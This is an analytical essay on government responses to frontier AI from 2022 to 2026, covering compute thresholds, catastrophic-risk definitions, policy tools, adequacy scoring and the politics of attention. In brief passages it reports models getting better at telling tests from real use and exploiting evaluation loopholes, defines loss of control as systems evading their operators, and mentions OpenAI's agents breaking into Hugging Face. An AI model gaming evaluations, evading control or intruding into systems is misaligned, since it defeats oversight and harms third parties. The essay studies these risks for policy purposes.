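# How governments responded to frontier AI from 2022 to 2026, and whether the response was adequate

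## Frontier AI and what governments faced in late 2022

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Most people first encountered the technology through ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy. Since then, governments have founded institutes to test such models, collected promises from the companies that train them, issued orders and passed laws. They have also withdrawn or delayed some of these measures. Much of this work concerned catastrophic risk, the chance that a model contributes to mass death or damage.

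### What a frontier model is

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, unlike earlier programs that only played Go or only predicted protein shapes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes the stages in which developers make one. In pre-training, a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward the answers they want and penalise the ones they don't. Finally, they connect the model to a chat window, a web browser or other software to make a system. Engineers call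 a system an agent when it can use such tools to pursue a goal on its own.

Developers do not program a model's abilities by hand, so they learn what it can do largely by testing it after training. Bengio and colleagues note that new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably and that test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. A government therefore has no design document that would show whether a new model is dangerous.

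The word "frontier" has no fixed boundary either. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) used it for highly capable models that might have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. The paper said any binding rule would need a much more precise definition. It also expected the category to change, because better defences could take a model out of it and more efficient algorithms could bring cheaper models in. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed number, and includes agents and robots that run on the models. That is workable for researchers but not for a company that wants to know in advance whether a law covers its next model, so lawmakers chose something they could count.

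### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example using the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip in 2022, which performs at most 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, which is about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as many chip-weeks. Real training runs need more chips because chips seldom work at top speed.

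Training compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of text, two to make a prediction and four to correct the weights. A model with 500 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. In a study for the European Commission, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list checking whether the two methods agree as one way to verify a company's declared figure.

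Deciding which operations to count is harder than adding them up. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent. Developers then began getting more of their gains from post-training and from letting models reason for longer before answering. By 2025 Heim, as a co-author of the Commission study, favoured counting every operation that directly adjusts the released model's weights unless there was a clear reason to exclude it. Erben and colleagues admit that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. California's legislature also chose a broad count that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

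Training compute is a crude measure, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing trade secrets, and it automatically excludes small firms, which cannot afford the chips. Heim and Koessler propose using it as a first filter to pick out models worth examining, then testing those models to decide what safeguards they need.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as a filter over time, though. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest training runs would pass a threshold set at ten times the current maximum in about 17 months. Algorithms also improve, so a new model just under the threshold can match an older one that was over it. Erben and colleagues would keep the threshold focused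 on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would require updating it repeatedly.

### Why so few companies build them

Money largely determines who can build leading AI systems. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the final training run is the smaller part of a developer's bill. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. Budgets have since grown a great deal. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone.

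Five developers probably have the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX), and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other organisations have chips too, but few have enough of them in one place, along with the specialist staff and the investors or revenue to keep paying for them.

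This concentration made regulation look feasible. Advocates of "frontier AI regulation" argued that governments could regulate only a handful of the riskiest models and leave nearly every other AI company alone. According to Ritchie and colleagues, critics answered that such rules would centralise power and focus attention on speculative dangers. A more practical problem is that abilities spread from the leading models to others. A developer can train a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one, a method called distillation. Some companies also publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run, and cannot recall them afterwards. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best of these open-weight models six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber ability. If that gap is typical, rules that bind only the leading companies delay the spread of new abilities by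 only months.

### The dangers

The concern about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could supply expertise an attacker lacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. "Uplift" studies compare people who have a model's help with people who have only the internet. The early ones, which had small samples, found little or no effect. A later one found that a model helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a bioweapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. Sceptics point out that an attacker also needs equipment, controlled materials and laboratory skill, which a chatbot cannot provide. Researchers cannot settle the matter directly, since a realistic experiment might itself break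 weapons treaties.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, because criminal groups and state-linked hackers have already used AI models in real operations. Models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws first, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders gain more. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had suffered a cyber incident. That is somewhat reassuring about everyday crime, but a poll of individuals would hardly register an attack on a power grid.

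Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot promptly stop. Bengio and colleagues focus on severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions for these: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never be capable enough or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that systems still lacked the necessary abilities, although models had become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations. That judgement rests on evidence from before December 2025, and the models behind it are now a year old.

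American state legislators have turned these dangers into legal definitions. California's SB 53 (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere. European legislators defined the risks more broadly, including harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

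### The rules on 30 November 2022

None of the rules then in force or in draft in Brussels, London or Washington dealt directly with any of this. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in 2021, and the draft was still moving through the EU's institutions. It sorted AI by use, banning a few practices and setting strict duties for sensitive applications such as hiring or credit scoring. That scheme works for a program with one purpose but fits badly when a company trains a model that can screen job applicants, write software and explain virology, and customers choose how to use it. EU lawmakers spent much of 2023 reworking the text to cover the models themselves.

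British ministers had decided against a new AI law. Their policy paper of July 2022 left AI to existing regulators, who were to govern uses of the technology, prefer guidance and voluntary measures, and concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". By that standard, a catastrophe that had never happened would be a low priority. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, warned that regulators lacked AI expertise, money and coordination. Changes of prime minister added to the delay. Boris Johnson's government, which wrote the paper, fell that summer, Liz Truss lasted 49 days, and Rishi Sunak had been in office for only a few weeks when ChatGPT came out.

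In the United States, Congress had passed no law imposing safety duties on AI developers. Federal AI policy focused mainly on competition with China. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred China from buying the most advanced computing chips, a strong measure that did not restrict what American developers could train. A few states had narrow laws, such as California's requirement that bots identify themselves to the people they talk to online. Ordinary criminal and liability law applied to AI companies everywhere, but it mostly takes effect after harm has occurred.

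Governments also had no testing bodies of their own to tell them what the models could do. The first state body for testing advanced AI opened in Britain a year after ChatGPT's release. Shortly before it opened, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that the only people testing frontier models were the people building them.

### The tools a state has

Gathering information is the mildest step a government can take. Officials can commission scientific reports, question companies or, with legal authority, make them disclose what they are training. This constrains nobody, but every other measure depends on it, because evidence about AI risk accumulates more slowly than new models appear. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

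Testing goes further, since officials no longer have to take a company's word. A government institute gets access to a model, ideally before release, and measures how much it helps with tasks such as a cyberattack. Most access so far has depended on the companies' consent. An institute that finds something alarming can tell the developer and the minister, but it cannot stop the release unless another law gives it that power.

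Governments can then ask for promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to write safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a developer tests for, the level at which it will act and what it will do. Twenty companies have signed, by CSIS's count. Promises are quick to obtain, and companies may accept terms that a parliament would take years to agree on, but a company that breaks a promise risks little more than embarrassment.

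Executive orders let a president or a government act without a new law. In the United States, an order directs federal agencies and can reach private companies only through powers Congress has already granted. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government and share their safety test results. Any later president can revoke such an order by signing another.

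A statute lasts longer and can create binding rules, meaning duties that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders. Under SB 53, for example, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Passing a statute takes time and compromise, because companies lobby and legislators bargain.

Enforcement is the strongest tool and the easiest to overlook. A statute works much like a voluntary promise unless someone reads the reports, notices what is missing, and is willing to fine a very rich company or keep its product off the market.

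The measures are ordered by legal force, which is an imperfect guide to how much each one changes what companies do. A law that only requires developers to publish what they already write may change very little. On 12 June 2026 the US government used its existing export control powers to cut off non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, and no state law on frontier AI had had such an abrupt effect.

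What governments have done with these tools since November 2022 may indicate whether they will respond adequately if the danger grows. An adequate response is one that keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, supposing the risk is real. A response can be quick by political standards and still fall short of that. The record is limited evidence because governments were acting mostly on forecasts, test results and incidents short of mass death, and they may behave quite differently, for better or worse, after a disaster.

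## What an adequate response would be

Nobody can directly measure whether a government's response keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, so people usually judge governments by things that are easier to see, such as how soon a law passed or how many companies it binds. These measures often conflict, so a government can look impressive on one and negligent on another.

### Seven standards

Speed is the most familiar standard, and it often conflicts with durability, meaning how hard it would be for a later government to undo the measure. Joe Biden's executive order on AI came eleven months after ChatGPT, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, but no single leader can cancel them with a signature. Changing the AI Act takes agreement between the European Parliament and the member states. (They did amend it in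 2026, so durable does not mean permanent.)

A measure's scope is the range of dangers, companies and uses it covers. It has binding force if an authority can compel anyone to comply. Company promises tend to have wide scope and no binding force, while the American export control action of June 2026 was compulsory but very narrow.

State capacity is a government's own ability to find out what models can do and to act on what it finds. It requires staff, computing power, access to the models and legal authority. Enforcement is the use of that authority against a particular company. A government can have some of these without the others. For example, it may have a skilled testing institute that cannot delay a release, or the power to levy large fines but no staff who can tell whether a company's safety report is accurate.

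*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides capacity into noticing new dangers, changing policy quickly and containing the damage after an incident. An outsider can check much of this, for instance whether officials have written plans for particular scenarios or rehearsed an incident with the companies. In late 2025 the study judged that the US government was still catching up, because most of the technical expertise was in a handful of firms.

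Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, judge a response almost entirely by the capacity it builds. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building institutions, powers to gather information, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Their main reason is that a state that starts hiring and legislating only when the danger is unmistakable will probably finish too late. They expect optimists and pessimists to agree on this, because most of the cost would fall on taxpayers and very little on AI companies. The weakness of the proposal is that capacity reduces risk only if someone recognises when to use it and is willing to act.

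A measure's effect on risk is the most important standard and the hardest to apply, because it requires comparing what happens with the measure to what would happen without it. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that measures to make society more resilient to AI harms work in practice. These include screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping offline backups of important systems.

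This doesn't mean governments should wait for proof. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They point out that people also used calls for "evidence-based policy" to play down the harms of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. Those cases show that people can abuse the demand for evidence, but not that it is always a delaying tactic, and some early rules do turn out to be useless.

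### Ordinary politics and the size of the danger

Any of these standards can be applied leniently or harshly, depending on what the response is compared with. One comparison is how quickly governments normally respond to new technology. The United States passed its first federal aviation law in 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight. By that measure, a government that opened a testing institute within a year of ChatGPT's release, or passed a law on frontier models within three years, moved quickly.

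The other comparison is between the response and the danger itself, regardless of how difficult the politics were. Winter and Bullock assume that AI may bring a transition at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution within years or decades. If so, they reason, almost anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth doing. Almost every government fails by that standard. Readers who find the assumption far-fetched will think the same responses reasonable or even excessive.

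The second kind of grade is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of danger behind it. If the danger turns out to be small, a legislature that met this harsher standard will have spent money and slowed useful products for little benefit. The first kind needs no estimate of danger, so it cannot show that anyone is safe. A legislature can deserve credit for passing a difficult bill and still leave people exposed.

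### A test of timing

One part of adequacy can be stated formally. Let L be the time from the first warning of a danger to the day an authority can enforce a measure against it. Let H be the time from the same warning to serious harm. The response is in time if

L < H.

Suppose a test reveals a dangerous ability, a legislature takes 18 months to pass a law, and the law's duties begin 12 months after that. L is then 30 months. If someone uses the ability to cause mass harm after 24 months, the duties begin six months too late, even if the legislature worked quickly by its own standards.

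A law must pass the test to prevent the harm, but a law that passes can still fail because it covers the wrong models or because companies need time to comply. Bengio and colleagues expect some protections against the theft of model weights, such as securing hardware supply chains, to take years to put in place. A stricter test would add the time needed for compliance to L.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give a related condition: control lags when capabilities change faster than institutions can respond. They add that such a lag would not prove that safeguards fail, because existing safeguards may have some margin left.

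Analysts can choose different events as the "first warning" and still reach the same verdict. If one starts the clock at a scientist's paper and another at a laboratory test a year later, the later start shortens both L and H by a year. It also makes the government look a year faster, so a published lag means little unless the starting event is given.

Whether a response is adequate depends partly on what evidence officials require before they act. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), security measures should depend mainly on a model's demonstrated abilities, without waiting for widespread use. A model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if no customer can buy it.

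### Why nobody knows the time to harm

A government can estimate L from its own past performance. H is unknown, so it is only possible to calculate the probability that a response will be in time. Suppose, for illustration, that after a warning there is a constant chance p of serious harm each year. The chance that harm comes before a measure that takes L years is 1 − (1 − p)^L. If p is 10 per cent, that chance is 10 per cent for a one-year lag, 27 per cent for a three-year lag and 41 per cent for a five-year lag. If p is 1 per cent, it is only 3 per cent for a three-year lag.

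The yearly chance of harm may also rise as models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year. A three-year lag would then carry about a 7 per cent chance of harm and a five-year lag about 28 per cent, with most of the added risk coming in the last two years. Whether a three-year lag is tolerable or reckless therefore depends on how likely harm is and how quickly that likelihood grows, which can't be determined by studying the government alone.

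The real p is hard to estimate because AI has not yet caused such a catastrophe, so there is no past rate to work from. Forecasts of AI progress also differ widely. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, would leave less time to adapt, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and a slowdown would leave more. H also depends on how fast a dangerous ability spreads. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), how well society can defend itself depends on the time between a developer telling governments about a catastrophic ability and malicious or irresponsible people getting it. In 2025 outside bodies had no way to track the systems that developers used internally for research, so some of the time to prepare could pass before any official heard about the ability.

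Even hindsight won't fully show whether the response was adequate. If a law prevents a disaster, nobody observes when the disaster would have happened. Ten years without a disaster could mean that the policy worked, that the danger was small, or that everyone was lucky.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous ability is much worse than building testing facilities too early. In the notation above, officials should compare L with a pessimistic estimate of H. The argument is convincing for cheap preparations such as testing laboratories and emergency plans. It is weaker for measures such as halting large training runs, where acting too early would also be very expensive. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026)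 favours conditional controls that governments revise as evidence comes in, because sound policy cannot rest on a single forecast of progress through 2030.

Governments can also work on the side of the inequality that they control. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, proposes measuring how long reports take to reach the authorities and how long institutions then take to respond. Collecting these figures doesn't require knowing H. Measuring the two delays separately would also show whether a government is slow to hear about problems or slow to act on them, which call for different remedies. The proposal still needs testing in pilot projects.

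### What the scores measure

Several groups have tried to grade the response as a whole. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares countries for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body that grew out of an annual conference backed by the Chinese government. Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. The writing group came from Renmin, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the World Internet Conference, and the contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Readers might reasonably wonder how such a group would treat China, but the study gives no country an overall score or rank, and its appendix describes the criteria in enough detail for others to check the grading.

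The researchers examined 24 countries, of which 13 were high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer. They looked for public evidence, up to 31 August 2026, on 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a law obliges anyone to report AI incidents. They grouped these into 22 indicators under six dimensions, then placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. The two highest tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

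| Dimension | Assessments in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator, with countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Government's internal organisation and resources (7 of 24) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems (6 of 24) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border notification and joint exercises (7 of 24) |
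| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting (6 of 24) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment (5 of 24) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5 of 24) |

The percentages are shares of assessments, not countries. The institutional dimension has four indicators, so 24 countries produce 96 assessments, 49 of which reached the top two tiers. The pattern is plausible because governments find it easier to write standards and create committees than to make companies report incidents or stop a deployment.

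But some of that pattern may come from the criteria, which are not equally strict. A country can reach the second tier on laws and policies with a pending bill and an investigation into one AI product, but on incident reporting it needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of officials receiving or handling an actual case. Company documents also count towards some indicators, so a country may do well on testing partly because its firms publish test results. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, which penalises governments that publish little. The study also leaves out military AI.

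Other attempts have graded documents instead of countries. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), posted in April on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, scored 21 laws, declarations, standards and company policies against 29 risks. A document scored 0 if it left a risk out, 1 if it only mentioned the risk, 2 if it had specific provisions, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body backed those provisions. The average of all 609 scores was 0.64 out of 3. When Franklin combined the risks into eight groups, 58 per cent of the scores were 0 and only 2 per cent were 3. Almost all of the 3s came from two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

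The low average is a poor guide to protection. If one law dealt with a risk perfectly and the other 20 documents ignored it, the average for that risk would be 3 ÷ 21, or about 0.14, yet people might be quite safe. The highest score that any binding document gets for each risk in each country would be more informative. One person also assigned all the scores, though Franklin published them with the supporting excerpts so that others could dispute them.

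Franklin's comparison of company policies with law is more useful. On alignment and control, the group of risks closest to loss of control, Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 and the EU AI Act 1.3. Anthropic's policy did better on scope, but the Act has more binding force because Anthropic can rewrite its policy whenever it likes.

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and researchers at MIT, classifies more than 950 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the classification, after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. Security vulnerabilities, lack of transparency and governance failures got the most coverage. Risks from many AI systems interacting were among the least covered. Because the models were tested on only six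 documents, the broad pattern is probably more reliable than any single classification.

All three exercises count arrangements and do not measure whether risk fell. A country could raise its readiness score by adopting a certification scheme that no frontier developer uses. A company might tighten the security around its model weights after a private conversation with officials, which could reduce risk without changing any score. Franklin acknowledges that a score of 3 reflects what a rule is meant to do, not whether it works.

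Averages across countries are also misleading because a few governments have far more influence than the rest over the chance of a catastrophe starting at the frontier. The five developers with the most computing power are all American. What Ethiopia or Thailand does has little effect on whether one of those companies loses control of a model, though it matters a good deal for coping with the consequences.

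### Whether adequacy can be defined

Better scoring would not answer the objection that the field has never agreed on what adequate AI regulation would be. Claims that the gap between technology and policy is widening are therefore vague. Sienicki and Sienicki show why by writing the gap as G = C_AI − C_control, where C_AI is what AI systems can do and C_control is society's ability to prevent and interrupt harm. Neither term has an agreed unit. Even if both did, knowing whether the gap was widening or shrinking would not establish whether it was safe. The equation can serve as a test only when someone justifies a critical value that G must stay below.

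Other fields have managed something like this, but AI regulation has no accepted equivalent. Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, distinguishes between what regulators do, how companies behave and whether the underlying problem shrinks, and prefers to measure the last where possible. International banking rules turn the vague aim of keeping banks safe into capital requirements that an auditor can check.

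The usual view is that governments will never agree on a definition of an adequate response, because they want different things. EU legislators stress individual rights, recent American administrations have stressed innovation, and Chinese officials put great weight on state control. On this view, a single definition would only make one government's priorities look scientific. This seems right for AI policy in general, since no formula can determine how much innovation a given privacy protection is worth.

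This argument is less persuasive for catastrophic risk, because no government wants an engineered pandemic or a system that its operators cannot stop. Governments disagree about how likely these events are, how much to give up to prevent them, and how much risk the benefits justify. The last two are questions of value, which the word "acceptably" in the definition of an adequate response leaves open. Better measurement would not settle them, but a legislature could state its own answers and let others hold it to them. California's SB 53 does this only in part. It defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe but sets no figure for how unlikely one must be.

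Until a government names a figure, inadequate responses are easier to identify than adequate ones. Whether a state prioritizes rights, growth or control, its response is inadequate if it cannot learn of a dangerous AI ability before that ability spreads, or if it learns of one but has no lawful way to act.

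## How political attention rose, fell and returned

Governments hire testers, legislate and use their powers only when someone in office thinks the danger deserves attention. Ministers paid a lot of attention to the dangers of frontier AI in 2023, much less over the next two years, and more again from the spring of 2026. Two older theories might explain this, one about how the public loses interest in unsolved problems and the other about what happens when leaders declare something a threat to survival.

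### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs proposed the first theory in *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay that Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. Downs thought public alarm about most domestic problems rises and falls in a regular sequence of five stages, with little connection to how bad the problems are.

| Stage | What happens | What it predicts for frontier AI |
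|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Some experts are alarmed, but the public takes little notice | Researchers warn for years with little effect |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | Dramatic events wake the public, and politicians promise a solution | A product such as ChatGPT leads to summits and confident pledges |
| Realizing the cost of significant progress | People learn that a solution needs money and sacrifice | Governments worry that strict rules would slow a profitable industry |
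| Gradual decline of intense interest | People get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over | Leaders stop talking about safety with the risk still there |
| Post-problem | Interest returns in bursts, and institutions created earlier carry on | Testing institutes survive, and incidents briefly revive concern |

Downs thought the problems that follow this path usually hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. Frontier AI fits this description only partly. Its developers and their customers benefit from it, and few people have suffered from it so far, although a catastrophe could harm almost everyone. But companies keep releasing models that do surprising things, so AI is rarely dull, and interest in it should fade less than interest in, say, traffic congestion.

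### From Bletchley to Delhi

Alarm about AI rose quickly in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI was also publicly calling for licences for powerful models, according to CSIS.

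Britain then held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, treats the summit as the high point of concern about safety.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, put innovation and inclusivity beside safety in its declaration. China did not sign it, as Ritchie and colleagues note, but did sign the statement at the following summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. That statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris audience that he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. India called its 2026 summit the AI Impact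 Summit, and by then, according to CSIS, the meetings were mostly about sovereignty, investment and adoption.

This looks like Downs's third and fourth stages, especially since Vance warned in Paris that heavy regulation could kill the industry. But the signatures are a poor measure of concern, because China stayed out of the Seoul text and signed the weaker Paris one, while British officials complained that the Paris text did too little on national security. The titles also changed for separate reasons, as *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) acknowledges, though every change was a move away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), whose analysis dates from before the Paris meeting, advised organisers to keep advanced AI as the core subject or at least give it its own track.

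### Counts and polls

Legislators remained interested in AI as a subject. *Policy and Governance*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts mentions of AI in legislative proceedings in 75 countries. The total rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, an increase of 21 per cent, and was more than nine times the 2016 figure. American states passed 49 AI laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports further growth and a record number of state laws, even as federal policy turned towards deregulation. These counts do not distinguish warnings about engineered viruses from speeches about data-centre jobs, so attention to the dangers could have fallen even as the totals rose.

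Public concern did not fade much either. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. It rose to 52 per cent in August 2023 and was still 50 per cent in June 2025, four months after the Paris summit. Worldwide, optimism and nervousness about AI both rose in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

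Leaders changed the subject while ordinary people stayed about as worried as before, which is awkward for Downs's theory because he was writing about the public. However, Pew's question is about daily life, not catastrophe, and worry is not the same as attention. Someone can tell Pew that AI worries them and still vote on prices. Gallup, another pollster, asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and Thingfinder points out that only the economy is a constant concern in the answers.

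### The return in 2026

Official concern returned before any disaster had occurred. In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI and robotics had begun the most profound technological revolution in history (Congressional Record, 2026). In April, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, the White House briefly considered reviewing powerful models before release. A House roundtable that month covered existential fears as well as worries about fake pornography and chatbots that handle government data (*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026, on Rep. Min's site). In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint call through the NSA for swift action on AI and cyber risk.

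Then in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found that this had surprisingly little effect on Congress. Three members had called for hearings and 20 representatives had signed a letter asking for them, but by 4 September no committee appeared to be preparing one. Legislators were busy with a budget, a war with Iran and the midterm elections, and the Senate had about eight working weeks left in the year and the House six. On 15 September the chairman of the House Science Committee issued a statement after a briefing on the incident (House Science Committee Republicans, *Artificial Intelligence*).

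OpenAI was by then asking for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on the company's behalf that the window was open "for now" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. The company also endorsed some state bills that it had not supported before, citing the recent jump in capabilities. Its urgency suggests that it doubted political attention would last, though it also had commercial reasons to prefer one federal law to many state ones.

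The return of political attention does not by itself refute Downs, who wrote that a problem in the last stage could enjoy "spasmodic recurrences of interest". He also allowed for parts of an old problem to become attached to a newer one that dominates politics, which fairly describes how AI safety came back through cybersecurity. But his theory is flexible enough to fit almost any outcome, since a decline counts as the fourth stage and a revival as the fifth.

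Downs argued that political attention mostly does not follow actual conditions, but in 2026 officials reacted to models that could do things earlier ones could not. If capabilities are driving attention, it should keep rising as models improve, even when no incident is in the news. If Downs is right, it should fall once legislators have to choose between a rule and the revenue it would cost. In September, Congress behaved much as Downs would expect. A few months of evidence can't settle the question, but the revival in Congress looks temporary.

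Government organisations may last longer than the interest that created them. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's theory using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it averaged 66 per cent higher afterwards. Many later changes were "successions", in which a new body replaced an old one with a similar task, as when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Four years of AI policy is a short record to compare with five decades, and organisational changes do not show whether an agency is effective. Still, California passed its frontier AI law in September 2025, when international interest in safety was low, so officials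 and legislators can keep working after their leaders have moved on.

### When AI became a security matter

The second theory is securitization, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. In their account, an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority declares it a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a nation, and the relevant audience accepts the claim. The audience then tolerates measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The theory is about how people come to treat something as a threat, whether or not the threat is real.

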